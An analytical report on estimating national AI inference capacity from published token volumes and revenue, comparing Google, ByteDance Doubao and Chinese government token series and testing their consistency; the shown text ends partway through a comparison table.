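# Reported Token Volumes and Inference Revenue as Gauges of National Inference Capacity

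## What is inference capacity, and why estimate it from company figures?

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce answers, as opposed to training, which creates the model. Inference capacity is the most inference work a set of chips could do in a given period, for a specified model and response speed. A country's inference capacity is a rough measure of how much AI it could use at once. Companies do not usually publish their inference capacity.

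Some companies publish how many tokens their models process. Tokens are the units of data a model takes in and produces. A token is often a piece of a word, but it can also be a slice of an image, sound or video. Google and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, have released such totals. China's National Data Bureau releases a national total, which passed 140 trillion a day in March 2026, according to Global Times' *Token calls exceed 140 trillion* (2026). Cloud companies also report revenue from selling access to models. An outside analyst might hope to use these figures to estimate how many chips are running the models.

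### Prefill and decode

A language model handles a request in two stages. In prefill, the chips process all the input tokens (the user's question, plus any documents or earlier conversation) in parallel and store intermediate results for each token in the key-value cache. In decode, the model generates its output one token at a time. For every new token, the chips must read both the cache and the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that define it.

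Some output never reaches the user. Reasoning models write long stretches of working before they answer, and these reasoning tokens go through decode like any others. Providers can also reuse the cache from an earlier request, so cached input tokens take much less computation to process than new ones.

Prefill is limited by arithmetic speed, while decode is usually limited by memory speed. The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a chip in decode loads huge blocks of weights, uses them once for a single token and then has to load them again, so its arithmetic units sit idle. Providers recover part of this lost capacity by batching, or processing many users' requests together so that the chip can use the weights for all of them each time it loads them.

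In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI calculated the output of a 72-chip Nvidia rack running Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. The simplest version of the calculation assumed inputs of 8,000 tokens and outputs of 1,000. In that version, the rack's total output rose with the number of simultaneous users up to about 870, beyond which extra users only slowed everyone's replies. A capacity figure therefore needs a stated speed, which Epoch AI set at 35 output tokens a second for each user.

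The length of the input matters even more. After calibrating its model against benchmark runs, Epoch AI estimated that all the GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000-token inputs, 6 billion with 25,000-token inputs, and 500 million with 128,000-token inputs, a 40-fold range with the same chips and model. Coding agents, which carry long histories of files and earlier steps, tend towards the low end of that range. Reasoning has a similar effect, since *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) found that reasoning workloads spend a larger share of their time in decode.

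### Load, capacity and what is left over

If a cluster can serve 100 units of work a day and serves 60, its load is 60, its capacity is 100 and its utilisation is 60%. Its spare capacity, from chips that are powered and ready but idle, averages 40.

Load also varies around the average over the day. It might be 90 in the evening and 25 before dawn, so spare capacity would range from 10 to 75. Operators also want some slack. The Next Platform's *We Need A Proper AI Inference Benchmark Test* recalls an old rule of thumb for sizing business computers, which is to run a machine at 80% and leave 20% for spikes. An owner who follows it would treat 80 units as full and count only 20 of the 40 idle units as free.

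Redirectable capacity is the amount that an owner or a government could move to another purpose within a stated time, whether the chips are idle or busy. Within an hour, the owner of this cluster may be able to offer the 20 free units, or 45 if it also suspends free chatbot accounts that use 25. With a month to renegotiate customers' contracts, it could perhaps offer most of the cluster. Redirectable capacity can therefore be larger than spare capacity, or smaller if, for instance, a customer has reserved the idle chips.

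A token count measures only the load on a cluster. A cluster that serves 60 units of tokens might be able to serve at most 65 or as many as 300.

### From tokens to chips

The calculation that links tokens to chips is short:

$$\text{chips needed} = \frac{\text{tokens per day} \times \text{computing per token}}{\text{chip speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 86{,}400}$$

The top line is the arithmetic needed to process a day's tokens, and the bottom line is the arithmetic one chip does in a day (86,400 seconds). Analysts count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single multiplication or addition. To add up different kinds of chip, they convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) does this by dividing a chip's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second.

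A hypothetical company that processes 10 trillion tokens a day, at 200 billion operations per token, needs 2 × 10²⁴ operations a day. An H100 running at 20% of its rated speed performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the company needs about 58,000 of them. It would need about 117,000 at 10% of rated speed, or 29,000 at 40%.

Manufacturers publish chip speeds and some companies publish token counts, but analysts have to guess the rest. The computation needed per token depends mainly on the size of the model, which the leading American developers keep secret. A company's total may also mix large models with small ones and fresh input with cached input. Utilisation is just as hard to determine from outside, and the mix of chips used usually is too.

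Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gives an idea of how much this matters. It worked in the other direction, from chips to tokens, starting with an estimated 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using for inference in 2025. Assuming utilisation between 5% and 30% and a sixfold range for computing per token, it estimated 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The range was tenfold even though the calculation used a single estimate for the number of chips.

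"Utilisation" has two meanings here. In the formula, it is the share of their rated arithmetic speed that chips achieve while working, and in the cluster example, it is the share of capacity in use. An analyst has to correct for both to estimate how many chips a country has installed, rather than only how many are in use.

Nick Corvino tried this for China in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a newsletter article that builds its estimate up from workloads. He estimated that Chinese inference needed 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. He assumed that 55% of the chips assigned to inference are busy at any moment, which raised the figure to 431,000, and a separate allowance for training brought the total to about 558,000. He then assumed that only 20% of all the AI chips China had ever acquired were active at a given time, since others were in transit, in half-finished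 clusters or in reserve, which gave a total of 2.8 million. The total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. The 20% assumption multiplies the estimate by five, and it rests on conversations and on ranges that other people had proposed.

The H100-equivalent is also an imperfect unit for inference, because it measures arithmetic and decode depends largely on memory. It can understate chips such as Nvidia's H20, which was designed for the Chinese market under American export rules and has about 15% of the arithmetic power of the H200 but unusually fast memory. Aqib Zakaria, who wrote the companion article for ChinaTalk, considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at serving models. The unit probably overstates Chinese-made chips, which Zheng Weimin of the Chinese Academy of Engineering told Global Times do well at prefill but lag in decode. The distortion also changes over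 time. A November 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

### Whose capacity counts as national

"National capacity" can refer to any of these:

- the chips on a country's territory;
- the chips that its companies own or rent, wherever those chips are;
- the chips that its government could command.

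Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies just over 5%. The Chinese ownership share excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The two estimates use different methods and dates, so subtracting one Chinese share from the other doesn't give a meaningful figure.

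Renting makes a large difference to how much computing power companies can use. Zakaria estimated in ChinaTalk that China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at home, and that its companies could use roughly another million (between 600,000 and 1.8 million) over the internet, mostly in Southeast Asia. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) explains that American law allows such rentals, such as Tencent's $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. American developers rent too. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

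A chip in Malaysia that an American company owns and a Chinese company rents counts toward Malaysia's capacity by territory, America's by ownership and China's by rental. If the Chinese company serves its app from that chip, the tokens may well appear in a Chinese total, but the Chinese government has only weak control over the chip. Malaysia controls the building, and the US government, as Tan notes, already has the authority to restrict foreign cloud services by attaching conditions to chip exports, though it has not used that authority. Even a model's developer may be unable to reassign the chips that run it. Epoch AI points out that when a cloud partner hosts the model, the developer may earn revenue from the chips without operational control of them. None of the counts above measures the capacity a government could command, which depends on law, contracts and how much time it has.

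### Why governments want the number

Rules on computing power have so far concentrated on training. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that the thresholds in the European Union's AI Act, for example, apply to the computing used to train a model. But a finished model's abilities also depend on how much computing its user can devote to running it. Test-time scaling improves results by using more computing on each problem, through longer reasoning or repeated attempts. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests as a rule of thumb that ten times more inference is worth about five times more computing in pre-training, the main phase of training. He warns against relying on this too heavily, because the benefit varies with the task. Still, if two countries have the same model, the one that can run it for longer on each hard problem should get better results.

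Capacity also limits how many copies of a model can work at the same time. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's hardware in 2025 could support the equivalent of about 7 million human workers on the tasks its models could then do. The 90% interval ran from 400,000 to around 300 million, so the central figure deserves little weight. Still, this equivalent workforce grows with the number of chips, and a country can add chips much faster than it can add people.

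*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, likens computing power to oil and to steelmaking capacity. The comparison with oil fails in one respect because, as Leicht notes in *Datacenter Delusions*, nobody can stockpile inference. A state can fill a petroleum reserve in quiet years, but it cannot save unused chip time, so in a crisis it has only the inference it can run at that moment.

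The direct way to measure inference capacity would be to count chips, but their owners mostly treat inventories as commercial secrets. Epoch AI (2026) therefore estimates the holdings of the largest American companies from Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending. When Zakaria asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves Chinese firms, none would say.

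US export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which gives anyone there who holds smuggled chips a stronger reason not to disclose them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all China's computing power. Small purchases are also hard to detect. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced 56 restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities and research institutes, which had bought them within larger contracts through uncredentialed companies. A Federal Reserve note (2026) treats the available data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound.

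Token totals get around some of this secrecy because companies release them willingly, as evidence of growth, and because tokens processed on smuggled or rented chips count like any others. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that Google's count mostly reflects computing effort and is a poor measure of how much people use or benefit from its products. But computing effort is what someone estimating chips needs to measure.

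These figures make it easy to mistake load for capacity. In the cluster example, that would put capacity at 60 instead of 100. A country whose token count doubles may have twice the chips, be using the same chips twice as much, or be running a model that needs less compute per token.

The other mistake is to treat sales as a measure of load. Revenue from selling model access excludes first-party use, such as the summaries Google's models write for its search pages. It also depends on contracts. Until 2026 OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models, and since a renegotiation in April 2026 it has received no share, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic books the whole amount from comparable sales through its cloud partners and pays for the chips. The same work on the same hardware can therefore add a great deal to one developer's revenue and nothing to another's.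 Both mistakes bias an estimate downwards, because a company can't sell more work than its chips do, and the chips can't do more work than their capacity allows.

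## What token volumes have companies and governments reported?

Google, ByteDance and the Chinese government have each reported token volumes often enough to form a series. They use different units and count different things, and most of the original statements are only a sentence or two long.

Google has reported two series of token volumes. One is a monthly total for all its products, which starts with figures the company gave at its developer conference in May 2025. The other is the traffic on its model APIs, which outside developers and businesses use to send requests to its models. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, updates the API rate each quarter in his remarks to investors. Pichai (2025) gave both figures in October 2025, but his next three sets of remarks, *Q4 earnings call* (2026), *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) and *Q2 2026 earnings call*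 (2026), updated only the API rate. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported the API rate for the third quarter of 2026.

ByteDance reports token use for Doubao, its family of models, through Tan Dai, president of its cloud business, Volcano Engine. At a Volcano Engine conference on 23 June 2026, Tan announced daily use of 180 trillion tokens and said growth showed no sign of slowing, according to Yicai's *Doubao's daily token use has passed 180 trillion* (2026). *Volcano Engine releases Doubao 2.1 Pro* (Li, 2026) gives the starting figure, from May 2024. KrASIA's *Doubao usage surges past 30 trillion tokens* (2025) gives Tan's figures for March and September 2025, and TechNode gives his figure for March 2026.

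Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Bureau (also translated as the National Data Administration), gave a national total for June 2025 at a press conference (TechNode, 2025). *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months* (Zhu, 2026) reports his figures for the end of 2025 and for March 2026. *Surging artificial intelligence data usage reshaping economy* (Cheng and Hu, 2026) adds a figure for the start of 2025, and *Explosive Token Growth Signals New Stage for China's AI* (GMT Eight, 2026) gives a total for all of 2025 from a government survey of data resources. The origin of the June 2026 figure of over 500 trillion is less certain because CCTV Finance, part of the state broadcaster, named no agency when it reported the figure on 27 August 2026. Wallstreetcn reproduces that report in *China's daily token calls have passed 500 trillion*.

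The table converts all of these to trillions of tokens a day, dividing monthly totals by 30.4 and multiplying rates per minute by 1,440.

| Series | Period | As reported | Trillion a day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May 2024 | 9.7 trillion a month | 0.3 | Google, May 2025 |
| | May 2025 | 480 trillion a month | 16 | Google, May 2025 |
| | July 2025 | 980 trillion a month | 32 | Pichai |
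| | October 2025 | over 1.3 quadrillion a month | 43 | Pichai |
| | May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion a month | 105 | Google, May 2026 |
| Google, model APIs | Q3 2025 | 7 billion a minute | 10 | Pichai |
| | Q4 2025 | over 10 billion a minute | 14 | Pichai |
| | Q1 2026 | more than 16 billion a minute | 23 | Pichai |
| | Q2 2026 | about 22 billion a minute | 32 | Pichai |
| | Q3 2026 | nearly 32 billion a minute | 46 | Rijo |
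| Doubao | May 2024 | 120 billion a day | 0.12 | Li |
| | March 2025 | 12.7 trillion a day | 12.7 | KrASIA |
| | May 2025 | 16.4 trillion a day | 16.4 | Volcano Engine |
| | September 2025 | more than 30 trillion a day | 30 | KrASIA |
| | December 2025 | 50 trillion a day | 50 | Volcano Engine |
| | March 2026 | over 120 trillion a day | 120 | TechNode |
| | June 2026 | over 180 trillion a day | 180 | Yicai |
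| China, national | Start of 2024 | 100 billion a day | 0.1 | Zhu |
| | Start of 2025 | just over 1 trillion a day | 1 | Cheng and Hu |
| | June 2025 | more than 30 trillion a day | 30 | TechNode |
| | End of 2025 | 100 trillion a day | 100 | Zhu |
| | All of 2025 | about 21,100 trillion a year | 58 | GMT Eight |
| | March 2026 | over 140 trillion a day | 140 | Zhu |
| China, agency not named | June 2026 | over 500 trillion a day | 500 | CCTV Finance, via Wallstreetcn |

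Google's monthly total grew fastest at the start, rising almost 50-fold in the year to May 2025 and less than sevenfold in the following year. In October 2025, Pichai said the total had grown more than 20-fold in a year, which implies that it was at most about 65 trillion tokens a month (2 trillion a day) in the autumn of 2024.

### Google

Pichai described the monthly total as covering "all our surfaces", so it includes first-party use as well as API traffic. API customers accounted for just under a quarter of it in October 2025. He did not define "surfaces", so it is unclear, for example, whether the total includes tokens used by Google's own engineers, who Pichai said were directing teams of autonomous coding agents by early 2026.

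Google also did not say how, or whether, it counts images, sound and video as tokens. Users had made more than 230 million videos with its Veo 3 model by October 2025, and over 150 million songs with Lyria 3 by the following spring. A total that converts all of these media into tokens could be much larger than one that counts only text.

Pichai also hasn't said how either series treats cached tokens. Suppose a coding agent works through a task in 20 steps and sends the same 50,000 tokens of files and instructions at each step. The total is a million tokens if cached input is included and little more than 50,000 if it isn't. Agents make up a growing share of use, so this choice could make a reported total several times larger or smaller.

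The API series has a narrower scope. From the third quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, Pichai defined it as tokens that Google's "first-party models" processed "via direct API use by our customers". "First-party" here means that Google made the model, and the series seems to exclude first-party use. The definition also leaves out other companies' models that run on Google's hardware. When Pichai gave this definition in October 2025, he also mentioned Anthropic's plan to use up to a million TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Processing Anthropic's tokens would use those chips without adding to Google's API rate.

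In July 2026 Pichai said that "our model APIs" were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute, and he no longer mentioned customers. He probably meant the same measure as before, since he compared the number directly with the previous quarter's 16 billion, but the shorter phrase could also cover calls from Google's own products. He also said that Google remained "supply constrained". If so, the API rate that quarter partly reflected how much Google could serve, and demand was higher.

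Google's figures on large customers are compatible with an API rate equal to 14 trillion tokens a day, but the minimum usage they imply is too low to confirm it. Pichai said that nearly 350 customers had each processed more than 100 billion tokens in December 2025, which implies a combined minimum of about 35 trillion that month, or 1.1 trillion a day. Later figures also imply only a low minimum, about 1.4 trillion a day, from nearly 500 cloud customers that had each passed a trillion tokens within a year by July 2026.

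### Doubao

Tan's figures are daily averages for the use of Doubao models. The reports do not give the averaging period or mention cached tokens. They also do not say whether the figures include ByteDance's own products, such as the Doubao chatbot, as well as Volcano Engine's sales to other companies.

The count probably includes video, because TechNode reported that Tan attributed its growth in early 2026 mainly to a surge in AI video creation and to the spread of agents. But Tan did not say what share of the tokens came from video, or how many tokens each second of video adds.

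KrASIA also cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that Volcano Engine handled 49.2% of the tokens in China's cloud market in the first half of 2025, ahead of Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud. Dividing Doubao's total by that share would give a reliable figure for the whole market only if IDC and Tan counted the same tokens. They may not have, because IDC measured a cloud market and Tan's total may include ByteDance's own apps.

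Volcano Engine also reports how many companies have used more than a trillion tokens. The number rose from 100 at the end of 2025 to 140 in March 2026. This count is cumulative, whereas Google's covers the previous 12 months, so they can't be compared directly. It shows only that the 140 companies together had used at least 140 trillion tokens over the life of the service, a minimum slightly above what Doubao processed in a single day that March.

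### China's national total

Liu has given the national figure in speeches and press conferences, and the coverage of them includes no published definition. According to TechNode (2026), the later 500 trillion figure measures the total processing that models do, rather than the number of users or models. The reports do not say whether the national total includes companies' first-party use, cached tokens, or images and video. They also don't say who collects the data, or whether the total includes tokens that Chinese companies process on chips abroad, requests from foreign users to models in China, or tokens from models that companies run privately on their own machines.

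Liu's agency exists to develop China's data industry, and he uses the numbers for that purpose. When he announced the 140 trillion figure, he presented it as evidence that the supply of training data had grown and that tokens were becoming something to measure, price and trade, but he made no claim about chips.

The total for 2025 is hard to reconcile with the daily figures. If use rose steadily from 1 trillion to 30 trillion tokens a day in the first half of the year, that half accounts for about 2,800 trillion tokens. This leaves 18,300 trillion for the second half, an average of 99 trillion a day. Use would have had to more than triple at the start of July and then barely change until the new year. More likely, the survey covered more kinds of use than the June 2025 figure, or officials later revised the earlier data upwards. In either case, the rise from 30 trillion to 100 trillion would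 partly reflect a change in counting.

### Where the 500 trillion came from

The reports do not link the 500 trillion figure to Liu's agency, so it may not be the next in his series. The nearest official statement came six weeks before CCTV's, when a spokesman for China's National Bureau of Statistics (2026) said at a press conference that daily use had reached "several hundred trillion". Liu spoke about tokens at a data-industry expo in Guizhou province in late summer, and Xing (2026) still used the March figure of 140 trillion when covering the event for China City News.

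Two later articles give a figure that may come from a different part of the government. People's Daily's *China's daily token calls have passed 500 trillion as of June* (2026) attributes it only to "data", but the article is about a software plan from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. On 23 October the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under that ministry, and several partners published a report on the performance of model services. It put national use in June at about 500 trillion tokens a day, nearly four times the December 2025 level, according to JRJ's *Daily token consumption about 500 trillion in June 2026* (2026). JRJ's article is a short summary labelled as AI-generated, and it does not explain how CAICT reached the total.

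If the number did come from CAICT, the last row of the table belongs to a separate series. The growth rates give some support to this. Liu's figures rose by 40% between the end of 2025 and March 2026, and reaching 500 trillion from his 140 trillion would take a 3.6-fold rise in the next three months. CAICT's comparison also implies at least 125 trillion a day in December, when Liu's figure was 100 trillion. CAICT's two points are therefore a safer basis for a 2026 growth rate, since they at least come from the same report.

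The number is also old. Dowson Tong, a Tencent executive, gave it as the average by July, according to EconoTimes' *Tencent Executive Links China's 500 Trillion Daily Token Calls to AI Growth* (2026). CCTV Finance was still reporting "over 500 trillion" as the latest data on 17 November, according to Yicai's *China's daily token calls have passed 500 trillion* (2026). After a year of such fast growth, use is unlikely to have stayed flat from June to November. The media were probably repeating the June figure, which would make it a poor estimate for the end of the year.

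### Averages, peaks and thresholds

Doubao's figures and the Chinese national ones are daily averages, but only one has a clear averaging period. Zhu reported that the 140 trillion figure was the average for March up to the 24th, the day Liu spoke. The others could be averages over a week, a month or a few days of high use.

The choice of period matters because use can vary greatly from day to day. Xing interviewed the chairman of a data company in Guizhou whose token use had settled at 40 billion to 50 billion a day. On its busiest day, the company had used several hundred billion, at least four times as much. National totals vary less because some customers' busy days coincide with others' quiet ones, but a holiday promotion or a popular new model could still raise an average taken over a short period.

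Google's API rate is harder to interpret because Pichai has not said whether it is an average or a peak. The conversion in the table assumes an average. In the previous section's example cluster, load peaked at 90 units and averaged 60. If Google's traffic had the same ratio of peak to average and 32 billion tokens a minute were the peak, the daily total would be about 31 trillion tokens instead of 46 trillion. The monthly totals avoid this problem, although Google does not say whether they cover calendar months or the latest 30 days.

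Many of the figures are thresholds that a company or official announces after use passes a round number, so the true value could be well above them. Volcano Engine put Doubao at 50 trillion tokens a day in December 2025. Three months later it reported over 120 trillion and described this as a doubling, which implies about 60 trillion around the new year. The two statements are consistent if the earlier number was a rounded minimum. At that rate of growth, a threshold that is a fifth too low is only about a month out of date.

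### Other companies

Tencent has described its growth without giving a volume. Liu Feng, who manages its industrial business, said that its Hunyuan 3 model received 68 times more token calls in its first week than the previous version, according to IT Home's *China's daily token calls pass 500 trillion* (2026). Outsiders can't convert this into tokens per day without a figure for the older model. Customers may also have switched from the older model to the new one, in which case Tencent's total grew by much less. IDC's ranking places Alibaba and Baidu behind Volcano Engine in the Chinese cloud market but gives no volumes.

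American companies have released scattered figures for the model access they sell. OpenAI said at its developer conference in October 2025 that its API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute, or about 8.6 trillion a day. That excludes ChatGPT, its main product. The figure is closest in scope to Google's API series, which stood at about 10 trillion a day that month. Microsoft said in July 2025 that its Foundry service, which sells access to models from several developers, had served more than 500 trillion tokens in the year to June. That averages 1.4 trillion a day, but use was growing quickly, so the rate at the end of the year would have been higher.

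## Do the reported totals agree with one another?

China's total should include Doubao's tokens and the tokens that companies buy through public clouds, and a year's total should equal the sum of its daily totals. An analyst can test the figures against these relations without knowing how anyone collected them.

### Subtracting Doubao from the national total

If the national total includes everything Doubao processes, subtracting Doubao's tokens from it gives the number processed by all other models in China. Figures are in trillions of tokens a day, and the first row uses Doubao's figure for May 2025.

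| Date | China | Doubao | Remainder | Doubao's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 30 | 16.4 | 13.6 | 55% |
| End of 2025 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| March 2026 | 140 | 120 | 20 | 86% |
| June 2026 | 500 | 180 | 320 | 36% |

Taken literally, the reported totals imply that Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and all the other developers together lost 60% of their traffic over the winter and then grew sixteenfold in three months. A CAICT forecast points instead to growth that winter. CAICT expected companies to use about 2,000 trillion tokens on public clouds in the first quarter of 2026, as many as in all of 2025, according to Economic Information Daily's *First national platform for monitoring token services* (2026).

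That forecast also makes the March remainder of 20 trillion look too small. The forecast is equivalent to 22 trillion tokens a day. If ByteDance's cloud handled half of them, as it did in 2025, the other clouds handled 11 trillion. That would leave only 9 trillion of the remainder for every other company's chatbots and all the models that organisations run on their own machines.

Some of this comes from rounding and differing dates. The March remainder is the difference between two large, rounded totals, so an error of 5% in each could put it anywhere from 7 trillion to 33 trillion. Liu Liehong's 140 trillion was an average for 1 to 24 March, whereas Tan Dai announced Doubao's 120 trillion on 2 April, after use had doubled in three months. At that rate of growth, Doubao would have averaged about 102 trillion during Liu's period, so the remainder would be 38 trillion and the rise to June a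 little over eightfold. Doubao's count may also include tokens from ByteDance's users abroad, which the national total may leave out.

None of these corrections removes the jump in the spring, but switching to CAICT's figures does. They imply a total of 125 trillion for December, or 75 trillion without Doubao's 50 trillion. Over the next six months, the total excluding Doubao grew 4.3-fold to 320 trillion, while Doubao grew 3.6-fold. Doubao's share fell only slightly, from 40% to 36%.

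People's Daily Online's *Daily token use has grown more than a thousandfold* (2026), published on 7 November, gives figures from the launch of a World Internet Conference report, and they still end with 140 trillion in March. This strengthens the case that the 140 trillion and the 500 trillion belong to separate series. Someone may have chosen the broader definition because it gave a larger number, but outsiders can't tell without published definitions.

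### The start of 2025

The official figure for the start of 2025 is just over 1 trillion tokens a day. Volcano Engine described Doubao's 50 trillion in December 2025 as more than ten times the level of a year before, so Doubao was processing somewhat less than 5 trillion in December 2024. Its earlier figures give a similar answer. Doubao grew from 0.12 trillion in May 2024 to 12.7 trillion in March 2025, ten months later. If it grew at a constant rate, its level after seven months was:

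$$0.12 \times \left(\frac{12.7}{0.12}\right)^{7/10} \approx 3.1 \text{ trillion a day}$$

By New Year's Day it would have reached about 4 trillion, so one family of models was processing three to five times as many tokens as the official figure for the whole country.

The most likely explanation is that the official figure covered only public clouds. Yangfan Chuhai's *Volcano Engine is on the attack* (2025) reports that models on China's public clouds processed 952 billion tokens a day in December 2024, and IDC puts the average for January 2025 at 1.6 trillion. The official figure of "just over 1 trillion" falls between them. Liu's figure of 30 trillion for June 2025 can't have covered only public clouds, because IDC's count for those averaged only 3 trillion a day in the first half of that year.

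This affects the growth rate that officials have publicised most. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion* (2026) describes the rise from 1 trillion to 100 trillion as hundredfold growth within a year. If Doubao alone was processing 4 trillion at the start, national use grew at most 25-fold. Anyone who wanted to show rapid growth had a reason not to correct the low starting figure. Officials were still using it in April 2026, according to the Fujian government (2026), long after ByteDance had published the numbers that contradict it.

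### The total for 2025

The official survey's total for 2025, 21,100 trillion tokens or 58 trillion a day, is hard to reconcile with the daily figures. The size of the mismatch depends on the path that use took between January, the end of June and December:

| Path | First half | Second half | Year | Daily average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant percentage growth in each half | 1,500 | 10,700 | 12,200 | 34 |
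| Straight line in each half | 2,800 | 12,000 | 14,800 | 40 |
| Highest possible if use never fell | 5,400 | 18,400 | 23,800 | 65 |

In the last path, use jumps to 30 trillion tokens a day on 1 January, stays there for six months, jumps to 100 trillion on 1 July and stays there until December. The official total is 43% above the straight-line path and not far below this ceiling. It is also 73% above the path with constant percentage growth, although *About 21,100 trillion tokens used in 2025*, a state television report (Liu Ying and Liu Boxuan, 2026), called the growth exponential. The straight-line path would match the official total only if use at the end of June had been about 65 trillion tokens a day, more than double the figure Liu Liehong announced.

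iiMedia's *Analysis of China's token economy industry chain* (2026) puts China's use in 2025 at 24,619.3 trillion tokens. This is close to the official estimate but doesn't support it, because it is above even the highest total that the daily figures allow. iiMedia must have counted something that the daily figures leave out, or made an error.

The survey's rules, set out in the National Data Bureau's *Statistical Survey System for National Data Resources* (2025), suggest some possible causes. Organisations fill in annual returns about themselves, and the bodies that compile the returns ask about any large changes from earlier periods. The rules do not mention an outside audit. Companies report how many models they have and how often people use them each week, but the forms have no line for tokens. The bureau may have added one for the 2025 round or taken the token total from somewhere else.

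If the forms did ask for tokens, a cloud provider and its customer could easily report the same ones, because the survey covers both companies that provide AI services and companies that use them. The rules also leave out companies below certain revenue thresholds, which would lower the total. The previous round produced about 14,400 valid responses, according to the survey working group's *National Data Resource Survey Report (2024)*.

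### What IDC counts

IDC counted 1,944 trillion tokens on China's public clouds in 2025, or 9% of the official total. It includes only tokens that companies use when they call models through a public cloud's model-as-a-service (MaaS) platform, and leaves out models that organisations run privately.

IDC's figures agree with one another, unlike the official ones. Yicai Global (2025) gives IDC's count for the first half of 2025 as 536.7 trillion tokens, or 3.0 trillion a day. The second half must then have averaged 7.6 trillion a day. Smooth growth from 1.6 trillion a day in January to 9.6 trillion in December is consistent with both averages.

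They are far below ByteDance's figures, however. Securities Times's *Up 1,500-fold in two years* (2026) gives Volcano Engine's share of the 1,944 trillion as 49.5%:

$$\frac{1{,}944 \times 0.495}{365} \approx 2.6 \text{ trillion tokens a day}$$

Doubao processed 12.7 trillion tokens a day in March 2025 and 50 trillion a day in December. Interpolating linearly between its reported figures, from an assumed 4 trillion a day at the start of the year, gives about 8,800 trillion tokens for 2025, or an average of 24 trillion a day. IDC's count covers only about a ninth of that total.

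First-party use could account for most of the rest. When someone asks the Doubao chatbot a question, ByteDance's model processes tokens, but they fall outside IDC's definition because no outside company calls the model through a cloud platform. The app is large enough to matter, with more than 200 million daily users in the first half of 2026, according to a LatePost report that Phoenix Tech cited.

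Chat alone probably doesn't account for the difference, though. IDC's figures imply that Volcano Engine's cloud customers used about 5 trillion of Doubao's 50 trillion daily tokens in December 2025. *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the app had 100 million daily users over the Chinese New Year holiday two months later. Dividing the other 45 trillion tokens among them gives 450,000 per person per day, about as much text as three or four novels. Chatbots reread the conversation before each reply, which raises the count, but few people chat that much. Either ByteDance's other products and its own staff use many of these tokens, or a minority of users generate material that takes very many tokens, such as video.

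The same arithmetic shows a large gap in China's official total for 2025. Subtracting Doubao's 8,800 trillion tokens and the other public clouds' 980 trillion leaves about 11,300 trillion, more than half the total, which would have to come from other companies' first-party use and from private systems. This remainder averages 31 trillion tokens a day, but the equivalent remainder for March 2026 was only 9 trillion a day.

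Yang (2026), in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, noticed that the known cloud volumes fall far short of 140 trillion and concluded that Doubao's 120 trillion was the missing volume. First-party use is a reasonable explanation for Doubao's size, but the two totals fit this closely in only one of the four periods compared above, so the match looks more like a coincidence than a confirmation.

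Differences in scope also explain why two research firms named different market leaders for the first half of 2025. IDC put Volcano Engine first with 49%, ahead of Alibaba with 27% and Baidu with 17%. Frost & Sullivan surveyed 700 companies and put Alibaba's Qwen models first with 17.7%, ahead of Doubao with 14.1% and DeepSeek with 10.3%, according to Huanqiu's *Chinese companies use over 10 trillion tokens a day* (2025).

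IDC ranked the clouds that serve models, and Frost & Sullivan ranked the models that companies use. A company that runs DeepSeek's model on ByteDance's cloud, Volcano Engine, adds to ByteDance's share in IDC's ranking and to DeepSeek's share in Frost & Sullivan's. Anyone can download Alibaba's open Qwen models and run them on their own machines, but IDC doesn't count that use. Frost & Sullivan therefore measured a larger market, at 10.2 trillion tokens a day compared with IDC's 3.0 trillion.

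Converting the shares into volumes removes much of the conflict:

| | IDC, by cloud | Frost & Sullivan, by model |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 49% of 3.0 = 1.5 trillion a day | 14.1% of 10.2 = 1.4 trillion a day |
| Alibaba | 27% of 3.0 = 0.8 trillion a day | 17.7% of 10.2 = 1.8 trillion a day |

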